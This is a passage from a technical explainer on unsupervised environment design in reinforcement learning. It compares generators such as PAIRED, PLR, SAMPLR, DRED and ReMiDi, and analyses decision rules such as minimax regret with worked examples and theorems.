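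The reward has to be right on every level the ranges allow. Suppose the robot earns a reward whenever an object is higher than the rim of the bin. That works for a half-empty bin, but if the objects are already heaped above the rim, the robot earns the reward by standing still. Before training, the designer can run a few scripted policies, including one that does nothing and one known to work, on levels from the edges of the space and check that the rewards rank the policies correctly. This won't find every error, especially in rare levels, where the reward is hardest to check.

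Mistakes in the level space differ in how visible they are during training.

| Mistake | What the designer sees |
|---|---|
| A feature that varies in use is fixed, or its range is too narrow | Nothing wrong: success is high on training levels and on new generated ones, and only tests on real cases reveal the fault |
| The range is too wide | Learning is slow or stops, or the student is equally cautious everywhere |
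| A real regularity is left free | Reasonable success on generated levels, but the student ignores a clue that a person would use |
| Some levels are invalid | A group of levels on which success stays at zero for every student and every scripted policy |
| The reward is wrong on some levels | High returns on certain levels from the first day, or returns that rise while recordings show no successful grasps |

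The mistake in the first row, as in the mazes with too few walls, is the most dangerous. Keeping even a few dozen real cases out of training is the best protection against it.

### Hidden facts and wrong odds

Even when the level space is well specified, a generator that chooses levels by the student's performance will change how often things happen in training. This is usually harmless. A student that practises in mazes with more walls than it will meet later only gets better at handling walls. It becomes a problem when the student must act on something it cannot observe, as in the card game with the hidden ace, because the student must then rely on probabilities. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) built a game to study this in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*.

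The student passes through up to eight rooms, kicking open the locked doors, and finds an apple and a banana in the last one. Only one of them gives a reward, and the student can't tell which. The apple is worth 3 points when it is the right choice, and the banana is worth 10. In real use, the apple is right on 70% of levels, so always eating the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points and always eating the banana averages 0.3 × 10 = 3. The apple is the better choice only if it is right on more than 10/13 of levels, about 77%. If a generator makes the apple right on 80% of training levels, the apple averages 2.4 points in training and the banana 2. The student then learns to eat apples, and in real use it averages 2.1 points instead of 3.

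A generator that selects levels for high regret can shift the odds in this way. While the student eats bananas, its regret is 3 on apple levels and zero on banana levels, so the generator supplies apple levels. Once the student switches to apples, its regret is 10 on banana levels, so the generator supplies those. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, the mix of levels swung back and forth, and the student did worse than one trained by domain randomisation. That second student averaged only about 1 point because it struggled to get through the rooms.

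The simplest fix is to stop the generator from setting the hidden fact. The program draws the right fruit for each level at the true odds, and the generator chooses only the rooms. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. It worked well in the fruit game, where the student benefited from a curriculum of longer and longer levels and still learned to eat the banana.

The designer need not do this for every feature. After a history τ of observations and actions, the value of a policy is an average over the possible settings θ:

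V(τ) = Σ P(θ | τ) × V(τ, θ)

If the history determines θ, one of the probabilities is 1 and the rest are 0, whatever the odds were in training, as long as both the generator and the real world can produce that setting. So for each free feature, the designer can ask whether the student will find out its value before having to act on it. The robot can see how the boxes lie, so the generator may freely distort how often each arrangement appears. But because the robot can't see how heavy a closed box is, it may learn to lift everything slowly if half of the boxes are heavy in training but only one in fifty is heavy in use.

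### How SAMPLR keeps the odds right

Naive grounding has a drawback when the hidden fact is rare and handling it takes practice. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a car on roads with black ice. At realistic odds, the student seldom skids and learns little about skidding. If the generator adds a lot of ice, the student may learn to drive slowly even in fine weather. Their method, SAMPLR, lets the generator choose how often ice appears but corrects what the student learns from it.

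1. The generator picks a level, perhaps a very icy one, and the student starts driving.
2. At each step, a program works out how likely ice is on the rest of the track, given the real-world odds and what the student has experienced so far.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact position and speed and redraws the ice according to that probability.
4. The student's action runs in the second simulator, and the reward and next state from there go into the training update.
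5. The drive continues on the original icy level, so the student keeps getting into situations it would rarely meet otherwise.

In the experiment, each tile of a track is icy with probability q, and q is drawn for each track from a Beta(1, 15) distribution, whose mean is 1/16, or about 6%. Suppose the generator picks a track where q is 0.6, and five of the first ten tiles are icy. By Bayes' rule, a driver who has seen those ten tiles should expect a share of (1 + 5)/(16 + 10), or about 23%, of the tiles ahead to be icy. The second simulator therefore has much less ice than the real track but much more than an average one.

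Jiang and colleagues tested the students on Formula 1 tracks that were longer and more complicated than the training tracks. At realistic odds of ice, SAMPLR scored 616, naive grounding 618, domain randomisation 581 and the uncorrected generator 543. With ice on 40% of tiles, SAMPLR scored 195, domain randomisation 95, naive grounding 75 and the uncorrected generator 43. So SAMPLR made the student more robust to ice without worsening its driving in ordinary conditions. At 60% ice it was still the best, but it scored only about zero. The uncorrected generator had shown the student too little ice because it found more regret on dry tracks, where returns are higher and there is more to lose. A designer therefore can't assume that a generator will make dangers too common.

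SAMPLR requires a simulator that can restart from any exact state, which most can, and it requires the true odds of the hidden fact. The second requirement is hard to meet for a designer who doesn't know the test environment. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating the odds from samples, though their experiments used the exact odds. The estimate has to be more accurate when the true odds are close to the point where the best choice changes. In the fruit game, any estimate of the apple's share below 77% leads to the right choice. If the true share is 70% and the designer estimates it from 100 real levels, the chance of making the wrong choice is about 8%. With 400 levels, it falls to roughly 0.1%. A designer without any samples can still check whether the best choice changes within the range of plausible odds. If the apple's share is certain to be between 50% and 75%, the banana is the right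 choice throughout that range, so the designer doesn't need to estimate the share.

### Starting from a small sample

Sometimes the designer has a few hundred real cases, which show what the test environment looks like but are so few that a student could memorise them. For this situation, Garcin and colleagues developed data-regularised environment design (DRED), which generates extra levels that resemble the real cases.

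Garcin and colleagues test this on a grid where the student sees only the neighbouring tiles and must find a hidden goal. In the real levels, green moss tends to lie near the goal and orange lava far from it, so a good student follows the moss. The simulator can just as easily produce levels with lava round the goal and moss elsewhere, where following the moss is the wrong policy. A generator with no information about the real levels will produce those too. They argue that in practical problems, too, the relevant levels are usually a small and highly structured part of everything the simulator allows.

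DRED starts with 512 sample levels. Before the student begins, DRED trains a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each level into a short code and rebuild the level from it. To make a new level, it picks a code between those of two sample levels and rebuilds a level from it. It then favours levels on which the student's prediction of its return was most wrong. The student trains only on the sample at first, and DRED adds generated levels gradually, because Garcin and colleagues found that levels unlike the real ones do the most damage early in training.

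On 2,048 new levels from the same source, DRED's students earned about 1.2 times the return of the next best method. Of 448 unusual levels that the sample was very unlikely to contain, they solved twice as many as the next best method, and on levels with nine times the area they solved three times as many. Students trained with the other generators did poorly even on the sample levels. One of these generators, ACCEL, makes small random edits to levels that are useful for training the student. Starting ACCEL from the 512 samples wasn't enough, because its edits soon produced levels unlike them. The same editing worked much better when Garcin and colleagues also limited how often the edited levels appeared early in training, which suggests that a good part of DRED's advantage comes from the mixing and not from the autoencoder.

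Garcin and colleagues built this task to highlight the danger of drifting away from the real levels, so the size of the advantage probably won't carry over to tasks without misleading clues. DRED also inherits the gaps in its sample. A feature that occurs in one level in a thousand has a 60% chance of being absent from a sample of 512, and blending two levels won't reliably produce it. The unusual levels in the test were new combinations of familiar tiles. A designer worried about something the sample lacks, such as a leaking container in the bin, still has to add it by hand.

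The designer can also combine the two methods, using DRED to supply realistic arrangements of the boxes and the warehouse's shipping records to set the share of heavy ones.

### The objection that the level space is itself a model

The 2020 claim concerns settings that are difficult to model, but the designer still has to write the simulator and choose its free parameters, which is itself modelling. If the simulator can't represent a transparent bag, no choice of levels will prepare the robot for one, just as with the slippery floor in the maze. The theoretical guarantees for generators cover only the level space. In his thesis, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) hopes that such methods will prepare agents for the real world, provided they have "a sufficiently expressive design space".

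This objection is correct, though limited, and making the level space enormous doesn't answer it. Jiang points out that useful levels become harder to find at random as the space grows, and Garcin and colleagues expect irrelevant levels to become a worse problem too. Generators that write environments as code widen the space considerably, but someone or something still has to come up with the transparent bag.

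A defender can reply that a range is much easier to state than a distribution. For 20 yes-or-no features of the bin, the designer only has to say which can vary, while a full distribution needs a probability for each of more than a million combinations. A range also commits the designer to less, because the worst case over it is the same however theTERM is scaled. Under domain randomisation the scale matters: if friction varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, half of the levels have friction above 0.5, but if it varies evenly on a logarithmic scale, half have friction above 0.3. The reply is strong for features that the student can observe. It fails for hidden facts like the right fruit, where the student needs the odds. It is also weak where the real levels follow a regularity, as with the moss, because separate ranges for moss and lava leave that regularity out.

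The other reply is that a student can learn skills that work outside the level space if it still observes the world in the same way and its actions still have the same effects. PAIRED's students reached the goal in 40% of attempts in a hand-designed maze called Labyrinth and 18% in another, where students trained by domain randomisation never did. Dennis and colleagues explain that the small patch a student sees in these mazes looks much like what it saw in training. The result supports the reply, but the students still failed most attempts.

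There is some evidence that language-model agents, which read and write text in every environment, can benefit from training environments that do not closely resemble the test. *EnvScaler* (2026) found that gains on a test did not depend mainly on how closely the training environments resembled it, and attributed the gains to general tool-use skills. It measured resemblance by comparing descriptions of topics and tools, so it could have missed deeper similarities. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes round a grid, carried over well to SciWorld, a simulated science laboratory, but the paper calls its evidence indicative rather than conclusive because it covers so few domains.

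Levels must share the meaning of their clues as well as their observations and dynamics. Reversing the moss and lava in the grid leaves each tile looking the same and the student moving in the same way, but everything the student has learned about finding the goal now misleads it. A robot that has learned to pick up rigid boxes may therefore manage an unfamiliar stack of them, but there is little reason to expect it to manage a bag of rice, which changes shape as the gripper closes.

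## What the generator should aim for

Once the designer has specified the level space, the generator needs a score for choosing levels from it. The score could be the student's failure, its regret, or a constant, as in domain randomisation. Decision theory helps to compare these options because it studies how to choose an action without knowing the situation in which it will be taken. Jiang separates decisions under risk from decisions under ignorance. Under risk, the decision-maker has a probability for every outcome, as when training a card-playing agent on a fair shuffle. Under ignorance, there are no such probabilities. For example, a designer may be able to say what could lie in a warehouse bin, but not how often.

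### Three rules applied to one table

Suppose the level space contains only open rooms, mazes and unsolvable levels in which the goal is walled in. The student can learn one of three policies, and it receives a penalty of 0.1 if it moves about without reaching the goal.

| Policy | Open room | Maze | Unsolvable level | Average return | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
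| Go straight | 1.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.89 | −0.1 | 0.8 |
| Follow the wall | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.66 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

Laplace's principle of insufficient reason treats all possibilities as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them, and selects the policy with the highest average return. Dennis and colleagues associate this rule with domain randomisation. Scattering walls at random gives every layout the same chance, but far more layouts resemble open rooms than mazes. If the three kinds of level come up 90%, 5% and 5% of the time, "go straight" has easily the highest average, at 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.05 × 0.1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.89. The student never learns to handle mazes because they hardly affect its average.

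Wald's maximin rule picks the policy whose lowest return is highest. *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* explains that Wald adapted it from game theory by treating Nature as an adversary. A generator that earns a reward whenever the student does badly is such an adversary. Here maximin selects "stay put", whose lowest return is 0. The unsolvable level determines this choice, even though no policy can achieve anything there.

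Savage's minimax regret rule compares policies by their regret, which is how far each one's return falls short of the best policy's return on a given level. The best returns are 1.0 in the open room, 0.7 in the maze and 0 on the unsolvable level. The regrets on those levels, in the same order, are 0, 0.8 and 0.1 for "go straight"; 0.3, 0 and 0.1 for "follow the wall"; and 1.0, 0.7 and 0 for "stay put". The rule selects "follow the wall" because its largest regret, 0.3, is the smallest of the three policies' largest regrets. The unsolvable level has little influence because all three policies come within 0.1 of the best return there.

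Rewarding the generator for high regret can also order levels from easier to harder. PAIRED estimates regret as the return of a second agent minus the student's. Under the maze reward of 1 − 0.9 × k/250, where k is the number of steps taken to reach the goal, a second agent that takes 20 steps earns 0.93, and one that takes 200 earns 0.28. If the student fails both mazes, the generator gets more reward for the short one. Once the student can solve that maze, the regret there disappears, and the generator has to produce harder mazes to keep getting reward. In Dennis and colleagues' experiments, the paths needed to solve PAIRED's mazes did get longer as training went on.

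The link between generators and decision rules extends beyond these three. Dennis and colleagues prove that, when there are finitely many levels and policies, every ranking of policies that meets two weak requirements has a generator that reproduces it. The requirements are that a policy ranks below another if its best return is lower than the other's worst, and that policies rank equally if they earn the same fixed return on every level. A designer who picks a generator is therefore picking a decision rule, knowingly or not. The proof shows that a suitable generator exists but does not provide a practical way to train one.

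### What happens when the generator aims for failure

In Dennis and colleagues' hopping-robot experiment, the worst-case generator made the task impossible once it reached full strength, but PAIRED's regret-maximising generator did not. Both set extra torques for each joint at each moment, based on the time but not on what the robot was doing.

The regret-based generator also lowered the student's reward, but a second robot received the same torques, and the generator got no reward for torques that made both robots fail. In tests with altered mass and friction, the student trained with the regret-based generator did better.

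This is good evidence that, with regret, the designer does not have to tune the generator's strength. It is weaker evidence against worst-case training itself, because Dennis and colleagues did not test a worst-case generator with a well-chosen permanent limit. They also did not test domain randomisation on the robot.

Their maze results support the same conclusion. The worst-case generator tended to put the goal out of reach, and its students solved Labyrinth in only 10% of attempts and the other hard maze in none, well below PAIRED's students on both. Unsolvable mazes gave the worst-case students nothing to learn from. Staying put could not help them avoid failure, since an unsuccessful episode earned zero whatever they did.

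### Why no rule meets every reasonable condition

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared decision rules by the axioms, or general conditions, they satisfy. Three of these conditions distinguish the rules in the table.

| Condition | Insufficient reason | Maximin | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the same level twice changes nothing | fails | holds | holds |
| Adding the same amount to every policy's return on one level changes nothing | holds | fails | holds |
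| Adding a policy leaves the order of the others unchanged | holds | holds | fails |

The example shows how the principle of insufficient reason fails. If each kind of level counts once, "follow the wall" averages 0.43 and "go straight" only 0.27. Counting the open room 18 times restores the 90%, 5% and 5% split, and "go straight" then averages higher. Random scattering has much the same effect because it produces so many versions of an almost empty room.

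Suppose every policy receives an extra 0.5 on the unsolvable level. This doesn't change what the student can achieve, but the lowest returns are now −0.1 for "go straight", 0.4 for "follow the wall" and 0 for "stay put", so maximin switches to "follow the wall". Maximin's choice therefore depends on how high the reward is on levels where the student's decisions make little difference.

A designer cannot simply look for a rule that passes all three tests, because no such rule can also ignore the order in which the levels appear. Suppose one did. With two levels, returns of (0, 1) and (1, 0) would be equally good. Listing the first level twice would make (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) equally good, and reordering the latter gives (0, 1, 1). The rule would then rate (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) as equally good, although the second has one more success. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making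 under massive uncertainty* (2020) uses this step to show that innocuous-looking axioms can force a rule to depend only on the best and worst cases.

The condition about adding the same amount to a level lets us subtract 1 from both returns on the third level, so (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) must be equally good. Success on one level therefore adds no value, and adding successes one level at a time makes (1, 1, 1) no better than (0, 0, 0). Any rule that prefers succeeding everywhere to failing everywhere must violate at least one of the conditions.

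Under minimax regret, the ranking of two policies can depend on which other policies are available. For a designer who cannot say how common each level is, this is less troublesome than a ranking that depends on the number of near-duplicate levels or on constant differences in reward between levels. That number and many of those differences are accidents of how someone programmed the simulator. The set of policies is less arbitrary, since it depends on what the student can observe and do.

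### When minimax regret guarantees success

Theorem 1 of the 2020 paper states conditions under which minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible. Every achievable return must be either a success, between S_min and S_max, or a failure, between F_min and F_max, and every failure must be worth less than every success. The returns within each class must also differ by less than the gap between the classes:

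S_max − S_min < S_min − F_max

F_max − F_min < S_min − F_max

Finally, there must be a policy that succeeds on every level that any policy can solve.

The proof compares each policy's regret with the gap C = S_min − F_max. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level can fall short of the best return only by the difference between two successful returns on a solvable level, or between two failing returns on an unsolvable one. Both differences are less than C, so its largest regret is too. A policy that fails on a solvable level earns at most F_max there, while another policy earns at least S_min. Its regret is therefore at least C, so it can't be a minimax regret policy.

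The worked table meets the conditions. Successes lie between 0.7 and 1.0 and failures between −0.1 and 0, so the gap between them is 0.7. "Follow the wall" solves both solvable levels, so minimax regret had to select it.

Dennis and colleagues show that averaging gives no such guarantee, whatever probabilities the designer assigns to the levels. In their example, one policy earns 75 on each of five levels, and five others each earn 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one. The least probable level comes up at most a fifth of the time, so the policy that earns 0 there averages at least 80. Averaging therefore always ranks a policy that fails on one level above the policy that earns 75 on all of them.

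The conditions of Theorem 1 are strict, and the reward in the 2020 maze experiments violates them. A success earns between 0.1 and nearly 1, and a failure earns 0. The rewards for two successes can therefore differ by almost 0.9, while the lowest reward for a success is only 0.1 above the reward for a failure.

Suppose a careful policy searches every corridor and reaches the goal at step 200 on two levels, A and B, earning 0.28 on each. A hasty policy reaches the goal on A at step 10, earning 0.964, but never finds it on B. If these are the only policies, the careful one's highest regret is 0.684, on A, and the hasty one's is 0.28, on B. Minimax regret therefore selects the hasty policy, which fails on a solvable level.

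The designer can fix this by reducing the bonus for speed. If the reward is 1 − b × k/N, successes range from 1 − b to nearly 1, so the conditions hold when b is less than 0.5. With b = 0.4, the careful policy's largest regret is 0.304 and the hasty one's is 0.68, which ranks them correctly. But discounting also rewards speed. With a discount factor of 0.995, even a flat reward of 1 is worth only 0.29 at step 250, which breaks the conditions again.

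Success in the theorem also refers to the average return on a level. If a policy reaches the goal quickly in 80% of attempts, earning 1 each time, and earns 0 otherwise, its average of 0.8 beats that of a slow policy that earns 0.7 every time. Where a single failure matters, as with a robot that handles glass, the designer has to penalize failures much more than delays.

### What the equilibrium theorem leaves unproved

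Theorem 2 connects minimax regret to PAIRED's training. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theorem assumes that the student, the second agent and the generator are at such an equilibrium, and that the second agent and the generator together are also making the best possible joint response to the student. Then the student's policy π_P minimises

max over π_A and θ of [U_θ(π_A) − U_θ(π_P)]

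where U_θ is the return on level θ and π_A is the second agent's policy. The proof treats the second agent and the generator as one player, since they share the same reward. Whatever that player gains, the student loses, and in such a two-player game an equilibrium strategy also minimises the largest possible loss.

In the worked table, both sides randomise at this equilibrium. The student follows the wall in 8 of 11 episodes and goes straight in the other 3, while the generator supplies open rooms 8 times in 11 and mazes the other 3. The student's expected regret is then about 0.22 on either kind of level, which is lower than the 0.3 from always following the wall. The generator never produces the unsolvable level.

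The theorem does not imply that training will reach this balance. If the student follows the wall, the generator gains most from open rooms. The student then learns to go straight, the generator switches to mazes, and the student goes back to following the wall. The fruit game in Jiang and colleagues' experiment swung back and forth in the same way. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that learning with several agents may not converge.

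The assumption about a joint response is also a strong one. Suppose the student and the second agent both always go straight, and the generator supplies only open rooms. Neither agent can improve in an open room, and the generator gains nothing from a maze where both would fail, so this is an equilibrium. Yet the student's largest true regret is 0.8. The generator and the second agent would gain only if the generator switched to mazes and the second agent switched to following the wall at the same time. Jiang notes that such equilibria exist, but adds that random differences between the agents and noise in the generator seem to prevent the problem in practice.

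Without the joint-response assumption, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the student does at least as well as the second agent on every level. This guarantee means little if the second agent performs poorly. They also tried two versions of PAIRED in which the second agent was whichever member of a group was doing best, so the generator had no fixed partner. Both versions produced less complex behaviour than the original and transferred less well to new mazes. This fits the theory, but results from a single type of maze aren't enough to tell how much coordination matters elsewhere.

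### How training can stagnate

Even a perfect equilibrium can leave the student badly trained. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives the example of two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the student. The goal is in the left arm of one and the right arm of the other. Reaching the goal earns 1, and choosing the wrong arm earns −1. The student can do no better than choose at random, which earns 0 on average. A policy made for either maze earns 1 there, so the student's regret is 1 on both, and no training can reduce the larger of the two.

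The level space also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal earns 0.9 and failing earns 0. Regret on these can't exceed 0.9, so an ideal regret-maximising generator supplies only T-mazes. The student satisfies minimax regret whether it solves every ordinary maze or none, because its largest regret, on the T-mazes, is 1.0 either way. Aiming for learnability would not solve this problem, because learnability is highest when the student succeeds half the time, as it does by guessing in a T-maze.

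Beukman and colleagues solve this by applying minimax regret repeatedly, to fewer levels each time. They call the result a Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret policy. In the example, the student first learns to toss a coin in the T-mazes. The method then fixes the student's behaviour after every history of observations and actions that could occur in those mazes, removes them from the generator's options, and looks for a new equilibrium on the remaining levels. The student can still learn to solve ordinary mazes because they look different from T-mazes. The process continues until no levels remain.

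They prove that these steps never raise the student's largest regret over the whole level space. Regret on the levels already used stays the same, and the largest regret on the remaining levels cannot rise. It may fall less than it could if the student were free to change all its behaviour, because some of the remaining levels may begin just like a T-maze, and the student has to behave there as it did before.

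Applying minimax regret afresh after each observation can undo the original guarantee. In Beukman and colleagues' counterexample, the student sees a clue that is right 99% of the time, then bets $100 on which of two levels it is in. Always following the clue earns an average of $98 on either level, for a regret of 2. But if the student applies minimax regret only after seeing the clue, both levels are still possible, and the rule ignores how likely each one is. The student then tosses a coin, which has a regret of 100 when measured from before the clue is seen.

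Their algorithm, ReMiDi, implements the repeated process. They compared it with a method that generates random levels, keeps those with the highest regret and trains only on them. In one test, the student had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. The answer was visible on some levels and hidden on others, where the reward was ten times as large. Guessing on the hidden-answer levels has a regret of about 19.7, while regret on the visible-answer levels is at most 2. Both students guessed equally well when the answer was hidden. When it was visible, ReMiDi's student always pulled the correct lever, while the other student, which had hardly ever trained on such levels, failed.

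They also mixed walking tasks for four simulated robots with levels that required an arbitrary action the robot couldn't know. The ant-like robot scored 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with the ordinary regret-based method. The two-legged walker scored 344 and 126, respectively.

Beukman and colleagues designed these levels to cause stagnation, and they say stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. If one policy can do well on every level, there is no irreducible regret. Most methods use imperfect estimates of regret, which can also keep the generator from settling on the worst levels. ReMiDi requires determining whether each history could have occurred on an earlier level. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in small simulated tasks, but it would be hard to determine in a complicated one.

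In the warehouse, closed boxes could cause the same trouble if the best grip depends on contents the robot can't detect. The generator might supply almost nothing but closed boxes, and the robot would stop improving on open ones. The designer should check whether the generator keeps producing levels where regret has stopped falling, and whether the student can still improve on levels the generator rarely produces.

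### Objections to minimax regret

Minimax regret fails the condition about adding a policy, so a new policy can change the rule's choice even when the rule doesn't select the new policy. Suppose the walled-in goal in the worked table turns out to lie behind a hidden door, and a fourth policy, "search for doors", earns 0.95 on that level and −0.1 on the others. The other policies now have much more regret on that level. The largest regret is 1.0 for "stay put", 1.05 for both "go straight" and "follow the wall", and 1.1 for "search for doors". The rule therefore switches from "follow the wall" to "stay put".

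Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats this kind of dependence on other options as the behavioural sign that a decision-maker perceives ambiguity, so on that view it need not be a mistake. The new policy is also somewhat relevant, since it shows that a level previously thought unsolvable can be solved. But this explains only why the order might change, and a student that stays put still reaches no goal on any level.

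A better answer for reinforcement learning is that the student is not restricted to four fixed policies. If it can choose among them at random at the start of each episode, the best mixture has a largest regret of about 0.58 and never includes "stay put". A student that can react to what it sees may do better by going straight until it meets a wall, then following the wall, and searching for doors only if that fails. The objection still has some force, because the new policy changes the randomising student's ratio of following the wall to going straight from 8:3 to about 1:1. In PAIRED, a new trick learned by the second agent can likewise change which levels the student trains on.

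Another objection is that a choice with low regret can still turn out badly. Jiang illustrates the rules with an ice-cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. A large order makes $100 in cold weather, $300 in warm and $750 in hot, while a medium order makes $200, $500 and $500. Minimax regret selects the large order because its largest regret is $200, compared with $250 for the medium order. Yet the large order has the lowest worst-case profit of any option, so the rule protects the vendor more against missed opportunities than against poor results.

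That can suit someone who will have to answer for not having done better. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommends Savage's rule for elected decision-makers for this reason. The rule is less appropriate for a robot that could injure somebody. The robot's designer should set a limit on harm that no gain elsewhere can offset, or make the penalty for injury so large that any avoidable injury dominates the regret.

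The most practical objection to minimax regret is that it ignores how likely each level is, even when the designer knows. If open rooms make up 90% of the levels in use, a student that follows the wall earns 0.23 less per episode on average than one that goes straight. Following the wall has the higher average only if mazes are more than three-eighths as common as open rooms. A designer who knows the probabilities and cares only about the average should use them to choose training levels. Rare levels may still deserve extra practice, because a failure there may be serious or may reveal that the student has learned the wrong goal.

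Many designers know something about the odds but not their exact values, and they can apply minimax regret to the plausible sets of odds instead of to single levels. Suppose 5% of levels are unsolvable and between 5% and 30% are mazes. If 30% are mazes, going straight earns 0.045 less on average than following the wall. If only 5% are mazes, following the wall earns 0.23 less than going straight. Going straight therefore has the lower maximum regret, and following the wall would be the better choice only if the top of the range were above about 47%.

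## How the environments are produced

Generating high-regret levels requires the best return achievable on each level, which is unknown outside toy problems. Existing methods substitute something measurable, such as a second agent's return or the student's own record on the level. Some methods use a network to build the levels, while others draw levels at random and keep the useful ones, an approach that has proved hard to outperform.

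Two earlier methods adapted the environment to the student. POET (2019) evolved terrains for a population of simulated two-legged walkers. According to Dennis and colleagues, it wasted a lot of computation because it generated many new terrains, tested every walker on each, and discarded terrains using a hand-chosen reward threshold. OpenAI's automatic domain randomisation, which trained a robot hand to handle a Rubik's cube in 2019, began with one fixed simulation. It widened the range of a feature such as friction whenever the student did well at the edge of the current range. It drew values at random within these ranges, so it could make friction more extreme but did not search for difficult combinations of features.

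### PAIRED, a generator that learns

PAIRED trains three networks: the student, a second agent of the same design, and the generator. In the maze experiments, one round of training goes as follows.

1. The generator builds a maze one object at a time, placing the student, then the goal, then 50 pieces of wall. At each step it receives the grid so far, the step number and 50 random numbers, which let it build different mazes. A piece placed on an occupied tile has no effect, so a maze can have fewer than 50 walls.
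2. The student and the second agent each attempt the maze several times.
3. A program estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks, with the estimated regret as the generator's reward.

Suppose the generator builds a maze where the goal lies behind a long wall, 50 steps from the start by the shortest route. Each agent has four attempts of at most 250 steps. The student reaches the goal once, at step 200, and earns 0.28 (ignoring the discount), so its average is 0.07. The second agent reaches it at steps 50 and 75, earning 0.82 and 0.73, and fails twice. The estimated regret is the second agent's best return minus the student's average, or 0.82 − 0.07 = 0.75. Using the second agent's average instead would give 0.32. Dennis and colleagues found that using the best return reduced the noise and gave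 the generator a more accurate reward for difficult but solvable mazes.

If the generator had predicted a reward of 0.40, the reward for M was 0.35 higher, and the update makes all 52 placements slightly more likely. The update can't distinguish the walls that made the maze hard from the others. The student's update makes the actions of its one successful attempt more likely. After more training, the student reaches the goal at about step 60 every time and earns 0.784. The regret on M is then 0.036, so the generator has to build different mazes to earn a high reward.

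The two agents can learn from the ordinary maze reward or from regret. If the program subtracted the second agent's 0.82 when the student reached the goal, the student would receive 0.28 − 0.82 = −0.54. Dennis and colleagues therefore spread the deduction over the episode, taking off 0.82/250, or about 0.0033, at each step. Even so, agents that learned from the ordinary reward went on to solve longer mazes, perhaps because regret also varies with what the other agent does. However, the settings that did best on a separate set of validation mazes used regret, so it is unclear which reward is better.

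The way the generator places objects mattered more. In another version, the generator went through the 169 tiles in order and placed the student, the goal, a wall or nothing on each. The longest routes that students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps with this version and about 15 with the original. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind mostly produces impossible mazes, where both agents fail, the regret is zero, and neither the agents nor the generator learns anything. A designer can check for this before training by drawing a few hundred levels from the untrained generator and counting how many a scripted policy can solve.

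### Why PAIRED was unstable and what changed

PAIRED needs about twice as much experience as training the student alone, and the designer has no use for the second agent afterwards. Its larger problem is that training is unstable. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, attribute this to the difficulty of training the generator. The generator makes dozens of decisions before it gets a reward, has a huge number of possible levels to explore, and gets a different reward for the same level later in training because both agents have changed.

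They identify two failures. In the mazes, the generator's entropy, a measure of how widely its choices are spread, collapsed before training ended. Entropy is ln 169, about 5.1, when the generator picks each of 169 tiles equally often, and 0 when it always picks the same tile. As entropy falls, the mazes look more and more alike.

The other failure appeared in CarRacing, a driving game where the generator sets 12 control points that define the track. The student's return on the training tracks stayed below the second agent's throughout, even after the tracks became much simpler at about 2 million steps. After 5 million steps the student still could not drive a plain round track, which the second agent managed easily after training with the same algorithm on the same tracks. An easy track that only the student fails gives the generator as much reward as a hard one, so its reward did not discourage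 easy tracks. The generator's reward looks normal during this failure, so to detect it the designer has to plot the two agents' returns separately, next to some measure of level complexity.

Mediratta and colleagues tried three remedies.

- A larger entropy bonus rewards the generator and both agents for keeping their choices varied.
- A random editor, borrowed from ACCEL, replaces the generator's network, while the gap between the two agents' returns still scores the levels.
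- Behavioural cloning adds a term to the student's training loss that grows as its action probabilities depart from the second agent's. If the second agent turns left with probability 0.9 and the student with probability 0.5, the term is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two agree. In one version, the second agent also imitates the student.

They report that in CarRacing the modified PAIRED transferred better than robust PLR, the strongest selection method, and that in the mazes it transferred about as well as ACCEL. Cloning addresses the CarRacing failure because the second agent has, by construction, solved the levels where the student is stuck. But it probably also hides the student's true regret, because two agents that behave alike tend to fail on the same levels.

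### PLR, which selects from random levels

Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) replaces the learned generator with a program that draws levels at random, as in domain randomisation, and keeps a buffer of those that seem most useful.

1. Before each episode, the program decides at random whether to draw a new level or replay one from the buffer. Replaying half the time is a common choice.
2. If it draws a new level, the student plays and trains on it, and the program gives the level a score. The level enters the buffer if it outscores the lowest-scoring level there.
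3. If it replays a level, it favours high scores and levels that the student has not played for a long time, since their scores are out of date.
4. The student trains on the replayed level, and the program updates its score.

A common way to favour high scores is to weight each level by 1/rank. In a buffer of 8,000 levels, the top level then gets about 10% of the draws made by score, so a few levels with mistakenly high scores can take up much of the training.

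Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), worked out what such a mixture guarantees. Suppose a share q of the training levels comes from a selector that maximises true regret, the rest are random, and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺. At equilibrium, the student's largest regret is then within

2 × (1 − q) × (B⁺ − B⁻)

of the smallest possible. With maze returns between 0 and 1 and q = 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing, because no regret can exceed 1. With q = 0.95 it is 0.1. The random levels are what weakens the guarantee, since they reward the student for doing well in ordinary, unstructured levels at the expense of the hard ones.

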